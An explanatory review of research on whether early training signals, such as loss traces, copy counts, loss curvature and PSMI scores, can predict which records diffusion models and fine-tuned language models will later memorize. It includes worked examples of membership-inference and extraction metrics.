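# Can early training signals show which records a model will later memorize?

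## What it means to memorize a record, and how a forecast of it is scored

A model has memorized a record when it stores the record firmly enough that someone with access to the model can reproduce it or tell that the model trained on it. A record is one item of training data: a table row, an image, or a stretch of text (also called a sequence). Models memorize only a few of their records, and anyone who trains a model on hospital files or private email has good reason to care which ones. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* whether a developer could identify these records in advance, from an unfinished training run. Researchers have since asked the same question about other kinds of model, and their answers differ.

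### Training, loss and checkpoints

A model is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes those numbers so as to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the data. The usual procedure takes a small batch of records $B$, works out which way each parameter would have to move to lower the loss $\ell$ on that batch, and moves it a small step $\eta$ in that direction:

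$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta \sum_{x \in B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_i; x)$$

The next batch follows. One full pass through the dataset is an epoch. During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that they can test.

Every record has a loss of its own. A classifier, which sorts images or texts into categories, gives each possible label a probability, and the record's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each from those before it, so a sequence of $T$ tokens has the average loss

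$$\ell(x) = \frac{(-\log p_1) + (-\log p_2) + \dots + (-\log p_T)}{T}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, $p_2$ to the second, and so on. A token with probability one half adds 0.69 to the sum, a token with probability one in a hundred adds 4.6, and a token with probability one adds nothing. Diffusion models generate images or table rows by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Their training procedure adds noise to a real record, and the loss is the squared error in the model's estimate of that noise. A record's loss trace is the series of its losses from epoch to epoch.

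A low loss on a record does not prove that the model memorized it, because the record may be ordinary enough for the model to predict well without having trained on it. Overfitting is different from memorization and shows up as a gap between the model's performance on its training data and on new data. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) point out that this gap is an average, so it cannot identify a single memorized record. They add that memorization usually comes before overfitting, so a developer who waits for the gap to appear may act too late.

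Biderman and colleagues motivate early prediction with the case of an engineer whose dataset contains a small part that the model must not be able to recite. This part includes personal information that got past the filters and copyrighted text that the engineer wants the model to learn from but not reproduce. If the finished model recites either, the engineer may have to throw away a model that otherwise works, and a full training run is expensive. The number of arithmetic operations in a run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters that trained on 146 million sequences of 2,049 tokens each, this comes to about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A warning after the first 23 million sequences would come with only 16% of the computation done, in time to change the data. *Position* (Biderman,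 Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, still lists predicting which specific sequences a large model will memorize as an open problem.

### Four measures

Verbatim memorization is the most literal measure. Take a training sequence, give the model the first 32 tokens as a prompt, let it continue by always choosing the most probable next token, and compare the 32 tokens it produces with the real ones. The memorization score is the share that match, position by position:

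$$\text{score}(M,N) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[S_{M+i} = G_{M+i}\right]$$

Here $S$ is the training sequence, $G$ the model's output, $M$ the length of the prompt and $N$ the length of the continuation. The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A sequence counts as memorized, or "extractable", only if its score is 1. Biderman and colleagues give an example in which the true text continues with a patient called Jane Doe who lives in the United States, but the model writes of a John Doe in the United Kingdom. Seven of the ten tokens match, so the score is 0.7, but the model has not leaked the patient's name.

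The choice of 32 tokens was partly to limit computation. Running a model over a text takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so scoring the whole dataset at seven checkpoints would have taken more compute than the training itself. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) instead uses 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation. It studies fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, so it also discards every sequence that the model could recite before fine-tuning. A single attempt with the most probable tokens can understate the danger of extraction. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts how many random attempts an attacker would need. If the model produces a continuation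 once in 100,000 tries, an attacker needs about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it.

Verbatim tests have a weakness, which is that they pick up a lot of boilerplate. A model can recite a licence notice because thousands of documents contain it, and deleting one of those documents would change nothing. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure the effect of the single record instead. Counterfactual memorization is the model's expected performance on record $x$ when $x$ was in the training data, minus its expected performance when $x$ was not:

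$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[M(A(S), x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\left[M(A(S), x)\right]$$

$A(S)$ is the model produced by training on a subset $S$ of the data, and $M$ is a performance measure, here the share of next tokens predicted correctly. The estimate uses 400 language models per dataset, each trained on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from that of the other 300. Its score is the average accuracy on it of the models that trained on it, minus the average accuracy of those that did not. An old news item in all capitals scored 0.65, while a stock-options notice with many near-duplicates scored 0.04. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models that trained on them could not learn them. The score is an average over many training runs, so it describes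 the training procedure rather than any particular trained model.

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a given record was in a model's training data. The simplest test labels a record as training data whenever the model's loss on it is low. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this test on an image classifier in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, and it was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, because easy images have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

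Their own test, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, corrects for this record by record. The tester trains many extra models for comparison (shadow models), half of them with the record and half without, and notes the probability $p$ that each gives to the record's correct label. The transformation $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ spreads these values into something close to two bell curves, with means $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and variances $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$. The tester then computes the same quantity, $\phi_{\text{obs}}$, for the model under suspicion and asks which curve explains it better:

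$$\Lambda = \frac{p\left(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})\right)}{p\left(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})\right)}$$

Suppose the curves have means of 6 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the model under test gives 5, the ratio is about 55 to 1 in favour of membership. A record is vulnerable if the test classifies it correctly with high confidence. Researchers treat vulnerability as a sign of memorization, although the records that LiRA exposes are not necessarily the ones an attacker can extract.

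The set of records that LiRA flags as vulnerable can also change a great deal from one training run to the next. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) found this in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* when they repeated the attack across runs that differed in random seed or training details, using a threshold strict enough to make false positives very rare. The ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable. This limits any forecast that takes the flagged set as its target, because the correct answer can differ between two finished models.

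For diffusion models the usual test works on what the model generates. Take a generated sample $x$, find the training record nearest to it and the second nearest, and divide the two distances:

$$r(x) = \frac{d(x, \text{NN}_1(x))}{d(x, \text{NN}_2(x))}$$

If $r(x)$ is below one third, the sample counts as a copy of its nearest record, even if the two don't match exactly. For example, a sample at distance 0.2 from one record and 0.9 from the next has a ratio of 0.22, so it counts as a copy. The threshold is a rule of thumb. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses it because it agrees well with people's judgments of which images are copies.

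This yields a figure for the model, the share of its output that is copied. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model*, turn it into a figure for each record, by counting the generated samples that copy that record. To follow a record through training they use Mem-AUC, a measure of memorization intensity that does away with the fixed threshold:

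$$\text{Mem-AUC}(x_r) = \int_0^1 \mathbb{P}\left[r(x_g) < \tau \mid \text{NN}_1(x_g) = x_r\right] d\tau$$

The integral equals one minus the average distance ratio among the generated samples $x_g$ that are nearest to record $x_r$. It is close to 1 when those samples are near-perfect copies of $x_r$.

The distance test takes little compute because it needs no shadow models, but it establishes less than the counterfactual measure does. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) objects that a sample's closeness to a record does not show that it depends on that record, since the model might have generated the same sample without it. The test also needs a sensible distance measure, which is hard to find for high-dimensional data. It can also miss copies of records that have near-duplicates in the dataset. A perfect copy of such a record lies close to both, so the ratio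 approaches 1 and the test classifies the copy as original. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a rising share of copies does not mean that more records are affected, because many samples can copy the same record.

### One pass or many

The usefulness of an early checkpoint depends on how many times training repeats the data. In multi-epoch training, the model has processed every record by the end of the first epoch, so each record has a loss and the start of a loss trace. Diffusion models trained on small datasets are the extreme case. Gu and colleagues trained theirs for up to 40,000 epochs, by which point more than 90% of the images produced by a model trained on 1,000 images were copies. With the full 50,000 images and a tenth of the epochs, they found no copies.

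Large language models mostly see each training record only once. The earliest Pythia checkpoint that Biderman and colleagues tested had seen 23 million of 146 million sequences. They could score the forecast only on those sequences, because the model had not yet had a chance to memorize the other 84%. They suggest that developers can get round this by putting sensitive text early in training, but that assumes text seen early is as likely to be memorized as text seen late.

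A second pass over the same data makes its records easier to identify as training data. Hayes and colleagues trained a small language model on the same total amount of text in two ways, once through a whole dataset and twice through half of it. They then measured how often LiRA ranked a training record above an unused one, where 0.5 is guessing. The rate was 0.620 after the single pass through the whole dataset. With the half dataset, it was 0.628 after the first pass and 0.744 after the second, so nearly all of the increase came during the second pass.

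The two kinds are less distinct in practice than their names suggest. Within one pass over web text, some sequences appear many times and others rarely, and *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) bases its analysis of Pythia on this difference. Fine-tuning can be of either kind. Borkar and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned for only one epoch.

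### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a developer has one million records, and the finished model will memorize 500 of them, a base rate of 0.05%. Partway through training, the developer uses an early signal to flag 5,000 records as likely to be memorized, and 400 of these are among the 500.

| | Memorized by the finished model | Not memorized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 4,600 | 5,000 |
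| Not flagged | 100 | 994,900 | 995,000 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged records that the model memorizes, here 400 of 5,000, or 8%. Recall is the share of memorized records that the developer flagged, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The 8% precision is 160 times the base rate, which is the precision expected from a random list. Accuracy doesn't help in judging the forecast, because the forecast gets 99.53% of records right, while flagging nothing would get 99.95% right.

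Precision changes with the base rate even when the forecaster's skill stays the same. Across the six datasets of Borkar and colleagues, the share of sequences that one of their fine-tuned models memorized ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.6% for company emails. If the invented forecaster kept its recall of 80% and still wrongly flagged 0.46% of the harmless records, its precision would fall to about 2.5% on the web text and rise to 89% on the emails.

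ROC-AUC measures how well the whole ranking separates memorized records from the rest, without setting a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen memorized record ranks above a randomly chosen non-memorized one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on the base rate, which allows comparison across datasets, but a high value can hide poor results at the top of the ranking. An ROC-AUC of 0.99 means that, on average, 1% of the non-memorized records rank above a memorized one, which is about 10,000 records in the example. If all 500 memorized records ranked just below those 10,000, a list of the top 5,000 would contain none of them. Borkar and colleagues therefore also report recall and precision for a fixed inspection budget, such as the top 0.5% of the ranking, which are closer to what a developer with limited time needs to know.

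False alarms and misses have different consequences. For each of the 4,600 false alarms, a reviewer has to check a harmless record or the developer deletes it unnecessarily. If the developer responds to an alarm by abandoning the run, a partly trained model is lost. Each of the 100 misses stays in the data through the whole expensive run, and the model may reproduce it once the public has access. Biderman and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize recall and can accept low precision. An attacker has the opposite priorities, so Carlini and colleagues judge LiRA by how many training records it identifies while wrongly flagging at most one in a thousand records that were not used in training. A test that does very well on that measure may still miss most of the records a developer is worried about.

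Researchers disagree about whether early forecasts can reach useful recall. Fang and colleagues think early signals are enough, because the memorization intensity of the most-copied records in their diffusion models spikes early in training. Biderman and colleagues found that early checkpoints of a language model miss too much of what the finished model memorizes, about half in the earliest case they tested. Borkar and colleagues predict memorization without a partial run of the target model, using measurements of the model before fine-tuning and the results of one earlier fine-tuning run.

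## The case for early signals in diffusion models

Early detection is most likely to work with diffusion models, because their training often repeats a small dataset thousands of times and a developer can check every record repeatedly.

Fang and colleagues make the strongest claim for diffusion models. They argue that a few records account for a disproportionate share of the copying, and that the model already copies these records intensely for a short time early in training. If that is right, a developer can rank the records after a partial run, deal with the highest-ranked ones, and skip monitoring the rest of the run.

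### Following each record through training

The main experiments use TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables that mix numbers and categories, on three public datasets. Adult has 48,842 rows from the 1994 US census, Default has 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, and Shoppers has 12,330 visits to online shops. After normal training, about 31% of the rows the model generates for Adult and Shoppers are copies, as are 19% of those for Default.

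The tracking works as follows. After epoch $e$, the current model generates a batch of rows, $\mathcal{G}_e$, and the researchers pick out the copies, meaning the rows with a distance ratio $r(x)$ below one third. A training record $x_r$ counts as memorized at that epoch if at least one row in the batch copies it:

$$m_e(x_r) = \mathbf{1}\left[\text{some } x \in \mathcal{G}_e \text{ has } r(x) < \tfrac{1}{3} \text{ and } \text{NN}_1(x) = x_r\right]$$

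Each record therefore has a history of 0s and 1s. The first 1 is its first memorization, and every change from 1 to 0 is a forget event. The cumulative memorization count is the number of 1s, and the cumulative forget count is the number of forget events. A record with the history 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 has its first memorization at the third check, a memorization count of 3 and a forget count of 2.

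The zeros and ones don't measure how close the copies are, so Fang and colleagues also track Mem-AUC. If two generated rows lie nearest to a record, with ratios of 0.1 and 0.5, its Mem-AUC at that epoch is 0.7. Their formal definition pools the generated rows of all epochs into one value per record, but their ranking method uses a separate value for each epoch, which an early warning needs.

In the last step, the researchers rank all records by how many generated rows copy them, tag the top 5%, 10% and 20%, and compare each tagged group with the remaining records.

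### The early spike

The model rarely copies most records but copies a small number of them over and over. In all three datasets, the 5% of records copied most often are first memorized earlier than the rest, "though not excessively so". The same is true of the top 10% and 20%.

Forget events also come earlier for the top group. Fang and colleagues plot the share of each group's forget events that have happened by each epoch. The two curves differ by at most 8.36 percentage points on Shoppers, 4.66 on Default and 1.28 on Adult. The top group reaches the same share up to about 650, 140 and 40 epochs earlier, respectively. Fang and colleagues consider these leads substantial, and all three differences are statistically significant.

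For prediction, though, the vertical gap matters more, and it is small. Suppose someone has to guess from the date of a single forget event whether it belongs to a top record, and both answers are equally likely. The best cut-off date would give the right answer 54% of the time on Shoppers and 51% on Adult. The p-values can still be very small, because a test on many events can detect a difference far too small to be useful for any one record.

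Mem-AUC separates the records much more clearly. The average for the top 10% rises sharply within a few epochs early in training, while the average for the other records rises slowly and stays low. Fang and colleagues conclude from this early spike that a developer can detect the records at risk without monitoring the full run.

### From a group average to a forecast

The tags are assigned in hindsight, and the spike is an average over all records in the tagged group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are in the top group, and only 20 of those jump from a Mem-AUC of 0.3 to 0.9 while the other 80 stay at 0.3. The group average still spikes visibly, from 0.30 to 0.42. If 27 of the remaining 900 records jump by the same amount, their average rises by less than 0.02 and the curve looks flat. A developer who flagged every record that jumped would get a precision of 43% and a recall of 20%.

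The first memorization of top records also comes earlier partly because of how the groups were chosen. A record that the model copies often is more likely to appear in any given batch, so its first copy tends to come sooner even if the model's behaviour never changes.

Chance also affects forget events. In their evaluations, Fang and colleagues generate as many rows as there are training records. If the batches generated during training are the same size, each record is the closest training record to one generated row on average. A record that the model copies 0.7 times per batch on average would be missing from about half the batches by chance alone, and would register a forget event at about one check in four. A record copied 0.1 times per batch would register one at about one check in twelve. Fang and colleagues interpret the top group's frequent forget events as sensitivity to parameter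 updates, but they don't separate this from sampling noise.

They do, however, report a test on individual records in an appendix. They compute each record's Mem-AUC every 10 epochs during an initial window, average the highest tenth of those values, and rank the records by this average. The window is 600 epochs for Default, so each score averages the 6 highest of 60 values. It is 2,000 epochs for Shoppers and, based on the reported running times, about 500 for Adult. They then check how well the early labels predict which records the model copies most often in the end.

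| Dataset | Ranking window (epochs) | ROC-AUC | Rough share of the top 10% caught by flagging 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 600 | 0.738 | 30% |
| Adult | about 500 | 0.765 | 34% |
| Shoppers | 2,000 | 0.801 | 38% |

The ROC-AUC values are the best direct evidence that early copying in a diffusion model carries information about individual records. Fang and colleagues give no precision or recall, so the last column is converted from ROC-AUC, assuming that the target is the top 10% of records and that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. Under these assumptions, the early ranking finds three to four times as many target records as a random list would, but still misses more than 60% of them. The real scores may well be distributed differently, and a ranking that is unusually accurate at the very top would do better than these estimates.

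It is unclear how early in training the warning comes. Fang and colleagues describe the window as much shorter than the full run, but they don't give the total number of epochs when they discuss the method's overhead. They also chose the window separately for each dataset. When they removed the flagged records and retrained, extending the Shoppers window from 2,000 to 2,100 epochs cut the benefit by more than half. They suggest that a longer window dilutes the early signal. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule, because the extra 100 epochs add only ten checks to 200 and raise the number of averaged values from 20 to 21. The large variation between runs may explain more of the difference. Either way, a developer with a new dataset would not know which window to use. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking can miss a record that the model starts copying after the window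 closes.

Monitoring added 5% to 10% to the duration of training runs that took about an hour. This estimate probably understates the overhead, because it doesn't include any additional passes through the network, and a diffusion model needs many passes to generate a batch.

The forecast also inherits a weakness of the distance test: a generated row may not depend on the record it resembles. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* tested this on variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model that compresses each record and reconstructs it. For each face image in a large collection, it compared a nearest-neighbour measure with the change in the image's probability when the image was left out of training. The two were not strongly correlated. The measure was a different distance ratio from the one Fang and colleagues use, so the result doesn't carry over directly,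 but a ranking by copies may not match a ranking by counterfactual memorization.

### Partial copies come first

A model can pass a check for complete copies when it has already copied parts of its training records. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) looked for copied parts as well as complete copies. To know the parts of each record exactly, they used data from an artificial grammar. Each symbol expands into a pair of symbols, and four rounds of expansion produce a string of 16. The grammar allows about 6.4 billion strings, and they trained on 20,000 distinct ones. An exact match between a generated string and a training string is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the test needs no distance threshold.

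A string's time to memorization is defined as the earliest training step at which it appears in the model's output. It was found by generating 100,000 strings from each saved checkpoint. This is the same idea as the first memorization of a table row, except that the match must be exact rather than close.

Parts need a correction. A model that has learned the grammar will produce some half-strings from the training data without copying anything, simply because there are fewer possible halves than possible wholes. Let $f$ be the share of all valid halves of a given type that occur in the training data. If the model generates $N_g$ valid halves of that type and $N_c$ of them occur in the training data, the estimated rate of copying is

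$$\lambda = \frac{N_c - N_g f}{N_g(1-f)}$$

For example, suppose a fifth of the valid halves occur in the training data. If a model generates 1,000 halves without copying, about 200 of them should occur there too. If 360 do, then $\lambda = 160/800 = 0.2$, as though the model had copied a fifth of its halves and composed the rest.

In the experiments, $\lambda$ rose before any complete copies were detectable. In the smallest network, complete copies made up barely 10% of the output even after 100,000 epochs, yet the model was already copying parts of the training data. The estimate would count any excess of training material as copying, even if some other bias in the model caused it. It still gives advance warning, because the excess appears before the complete copies whatever its cause.

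$\lambda$ has two drawbacks as a way of picking out records. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues calculate it for types of half-string and average over them, so it shows which patterns the model repeats but not which individual strings. Calculating it also requires knowing the building blocks of the data and how many valid combinations exist, which no one knows for a hospital table or a collection of photographs.

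Each record has its own time to memorization, which varied with how common the record's parts were. Strings made of common parts appeared in the output earlier than strings made of rare parts. The same held for a model trained on 10,000 photographs of faces, where labels such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick" were used to estimate how common each face was. These results are averages over records of similar likelihood. The pattern disappeared when the rare choices were at the top level of the grammar, and with only 1,000 faces the relationship was no longer linear.

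The first records a model copies may not be the ones it copies most by the end, though the case for early ranking would be stronger if they were. In *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and counted how often each training image was copied. The most copied images tended to be isolated, far from their ten nearest neighbours. An early ranking could then put typical records at the top while the model later copied unusual ones more often.

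The two findings can both be true because one concerns when copying starts and the other how often it happens, and because a face with common attributes may still be isolated in pixel distance. The distance test also counts samples as copies more readily when the record is isolated. If the nearest other record is at distance 8, any generated sample within distance 2 counts as a copy, but if it is at distance 1, the sample must come within about 0.25 to be sure of counting. Merger and Goldt applied the same test to real test images as a baseline, which guards against mistaking this effect for memorization. Fang and colleagues report no comparable check for their rankings.

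### Loss curvature

All of these methods have to generate many samples. The traditional check takes less computation. Developers watch the loss on records kept out of training, and when this held-out loss stops falling, they take it as a sign of overfitting.

Rising held-out loss is an unreliable warning of memorization. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 4,096 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The held-out loss fell throughout training at every dataset size, even in models that came to produce mostly copies. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* reports a similar result for a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits. With the higher of two learning rates, the most strongly memorized digits already had high memorization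 scores before any gap opened between training loss and test loss. By contrast, in Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments on strings, the test loss generally began to rise before the model started to overproduce common parts. Whether held-out loss gives a warning seems to depend on the data and the model.

Sule and colleagues propose to watch the curvature of the loss instead. Change the pixels of an image slightly and the loss changes. Curvature measures how abruptly the slope of the loss changes as the pixels do:

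$$\text{Curv}(x) = \left\|\nabla_x^2\, \ell(\theta; x)\right\|_F^2$$

The symbol $\nabla_x^2$ stands for the table of all second derivatives with respect to the pixels, and the formula adds up their squares. Curvature is high if the image sits in a narrow dip of the loss, where the model does well on that exact image but much worse on slightly different ones. Computing curvature requires no generated samples.

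Average curvature on the training images rose along with the share of copies. The rise alone was a poor alarm, because it had begun while the share of copies was still flat. A comparison with held-out images worked better. In models trained on small grey photographs of faces, the two averages stayed together at first and separated at about the step where copying began to accelerate. With 128 faces this was around step 1,000, and with 10,240 faces around step 100,000, so the signal moved with the event it was supposed to mark. Sule and colleagues express the separation as a relative gap:

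$$\Delta\text{Curv} = \frac{\left|\overline{\text{Curv}}_{\text{train}} - \overline{\text{Curv}}_{\text{held-out}}\right|}{\overline{\text{Curv}}_{\text{train}}}$$

A developer could stop training when the gap passes a chosen threshold, but the threshold is hard to choose. Sule and colleagues suggest stopping when the gap peaks. On ImageNet the gap peaked at around step 100,000, when most of the models were already memorizing. The model trained on 128 images produced its first copies at step 3,000, and by step 150,000 its output was 99.8% copies. They concede that memorization is already high at the peak and that finding its onset would take a better statistic.

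Curvature is even less useful for identifying which records are at risk. When copying begins, the copied images have higher curvature on average than the others. But once the model is copying heavily, an image's curvature does not predict how many copies of it the model will generate. A developer can use this kind of alarm to decide when to stop the run or change its settings, but not to decide which records to remove.

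Sule and colleagues try to recover a signal for single images using counterfactual memorization. Under a long list of assumptions, they prove an upper limit on the effect of leaving an image out of training. The limit depends on the image's distance to its nearest neighbour and its curvature in a model that never trained on it. It is lower for an image with low curvature and a close neighbour, but high curvature does not show that an image will be memorized. To test this, they removed the ten most copied images from a dataset, trained a second model on the rest, and followed both models' losses on those ten. The curvature in the second model roughly tracked the difference in loss until late in training, when the two diverged. The test covers ten images per dataset, all chosen because the first model had already copied them heavily.

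## The case for early signals in fine-tuned language models

Some of the conditions that favour early detection in diffusion models also apply to fine-tuning language models. The dataset is usually small, training may run for several epochs, and the developer can check every record. Borkar and colleagues point out that developers fine-tune models far more often than they pretrain them and usually control the fine-tuning data, so they can inspect or remove a flagged record.

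Two research groups have tried to predict memorization partway through fine-tuning. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and Analyzing Memorization Within Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tune models for classification and look for records whose label does not fit what the model has learned so far. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tune models to generate text and look for sequences that the model already reproduces in fragments.

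### Labels that do not fit

The classification task is answering multiple-choice questions. A record consists of a question and its correct answer, the label. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune until the median training loss has fallen by 95%, then pause.
2. Run every record through the paused model once and save its hidden representation, the list of numbers from which the model's last layer computes an answer.
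3. Score how well each representation fits the record's label.
4. Flag every record that scores zero or less, decide what to do about it, and resume training.

The timing of the pause follows from how these models learn. A model first learns simple patterns that answer most of the questions. The median loss, which reflects typical records, drops quickly even though a few hard records still have a high loss. Dentan and colleagues expect the model to memorize many of these hard records later, because the patterns it has learned so far don't cover them. They rely on earlier work by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who found that models tend to memorize atypical records.

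The score in step 3 is pointwise sliced mutual information, or PSMI. For a record with hidden representation $x$ and label $y$, it is

$$\text{PSMI}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\log \frac{p(u^\top x,\, y)}{p(u^\top x)\, p(y)}\right]$$

In Llama 2, one of the models Dentan and colleagues tested, $x$ is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector $u$ is a random direction in that space, and $u^\top x$ is a single number giving the record's position along it. The fraction compares how often this position and this label occur together with how often they would if they were independent. To estimate it, the researchers fit a bell curve to the positions of the records with each label. They then average the fraction's logarithm over 2,000 random directions.

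Suppose half the records have label A and half have label B. Along one direction, the A records are centred on 2 and the B records on −2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A record with label A at position 2 has a value of 0.69, because A is about twice as likely there as in the whole dataset. A record with label B at the same position has a value of −7.3. At position 0 both labels are equally likely, so the position gives no information about the label and the value is zero.

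That makes zero a natural threshold. A negative score means that the representation makes the record's own label less likely than it would be if one knew nothing about the record. A developer can use this threshold without tuning it, which would require knowing which records the finished model memorizes. Real scores are much closer to zero than those in the example, because a random direction usually gives little information about the label. The average information per direction was about 0.0045. With 2,000 directions, Dentan and colleagues put the margin of error at about a twentieth of that. This margin applies to the average over all records, and a single record's score can vary more with the choice of directions.

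A theorem supports the threshold under strong assumptions. It assumes that there are two equally common labels and that typical records follow a bell curve around a different centre for each label. The remaining records are outliers, which may lie anywhere and are equally likely to have either label, regardless of position. Under these conditions, the average PSMI is above zero for typical records and zero or below for outliers. In the example, an outlier at position 2 would get 0.69 half the time and −7.3 the other half, for an average of −3.3. A revised version of the paper, published at the ECAI conference in 2025, gives an average of exactly zero for outliers. That result holds only if the probabilities in the formula are those among outliers, whereas the method estimates them from all records.

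The theorem shows that outliers score low on average, but only experiments link outliers to memorization. Even if typical records average above zero, an individual one can still score below zero. Two of the three datasets in the experiments also have more than two possible answers.

### How many vulnerable records the pause catches

Dentan and colleagues tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma. They fine-tuned the models on questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; ARC, which covers science; and ETHICS, which asks for moral judgments. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. To find out which records a model had memorized, they ran LiRA with 100 shadow models. This took so much computation that they tested only five of the nine possible combinations of model and dataset.

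In the 2025 version, a record counts as memorized if the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio is at least 4, which means a ratio of at least about 55 to 1. With its threshold at zero, the method flagged 65.8% of the memorized records (the true positive rate, or recall) and 23.3% of the non-memorized records (the false positive rate).

If the model memorizes one record in ten, the developer would have to inspect 28% of the dataset, and 24% of the flags would be correct. If it memorizes one in a hundred, fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct. The forecast does much better than chance but misses a third of the vulnerable records.

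The first version of the paper reported stronger results, with 88.7% of memorized records flagged and 15.3% false positives. Its models trained for ten epochs instead of one, and it counted the 10% of records with the highest LiRA scores as memorized. Because both the length of training and the definition of "memorized" changed between versions, it is hard to say which made the difference. A longer run may help because it gives the model more time to memorize the hard records. The warning also comes relatively earlier in a longer run, since a pause at epoch 0.2 or 0.4 is 2% to 4% of the way through ten epochs but 20% to 40% of the way through one.

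LiRA is a reasonable target for a classifier, because a classifier learns to give an answer rather than to recite the question. Dentan and colleagues compared LiRA with counterfactual memorization in models trained for ten epochs. The rank correlation (1 means an identical order) was above 0.75 for every combination of model and dataset, and reached 0.88 for Mistral on ARC. Agreement was closest among strongly memorized records. The comparison used LiRA's success rate over many models, but the forecast concerns one particular model, so Jebreel and colleagues' finding that the flagged set changes from run to run still applies.

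### Flagging records before the model memorizes them

The baseline adapts Biderman and colleagues' checkpoint method, which assumes that the finished model will memorize whatever an early checkpoint has memorized. A classifier does not generate text, so the adapted version runs LiRA on the paused model. In the first version of the paper, this forecast was barely better than guessing. Dentan and colleagues conclude that the records PSMI flags are not yet memorized at the pause, so the developer still has time to remove or anonymize them.

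They argue that the baseline fails because it waits for memorization to appear, which is an inherent limit of that approach. They calculate that the original method found about half of the memorized sequences after 16% of a pretraining run, with a false positive rate of 0.05%. In their own one-epoch runs, the adapted version came close to those figures only after 60% of the run.

The two recall figures may not be comparable. Biderman and colleagues scored their forecast only on sequences the model had already seen. At epoch 0.2 of a one-epoch run, the model has seen only a fifth of its records and can't have memorized the rest. If Dentan and colleagues' evaluation covers the whole dataset and the records are in random order, even a perfect test of the paused model would find only about a fifth of the records that end up memorized. By epoch 0.6 the limit is about three fifths, so finding half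 of all memorized records would mean finding roughly 85% of those already seen. Much of the baseline's weakness could then come from records the model hasn't reached yet, rather than from a delay in memorizing the ones it has seen. PSMI has an advantage because it can score a record before the model trains on it.

Early prediction also takes much less computation than training shadow models. In the first version, Dentan and colleagues estimated that it takes about two thirds of an epoch in total, including the training before the pause. They calculated that training 100 shadow models for ten epochs each would take 1,500 times as much computation. By the same arithmetic, training them for one epoch each would take about 150 times as much. The developer has to do the training before the pause anyway, and loses it only if the warning leads to a restart.

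The choice of when to pause is less exact than the 95% rule suggests. Dentan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 0.2 epochs, and the median loss had fallen as follows:

| Dataset and model | Fall by epoch 0.2 | Fall by epoch 0.4 | Pause used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Mistral | 93.7% | 98.0% | 0.2 |
| ETHICS, Mistral | 86.0% | 95.2% | 0.4 |
| MMLU, Mistral | 99.0% | 99.8% | 0.2 |
| MMLU, Llama 2 | 91.7% | 98.2% | 0.4 |
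| MMLU, Gemma | 99.5% | 99.6% | 0.2 |

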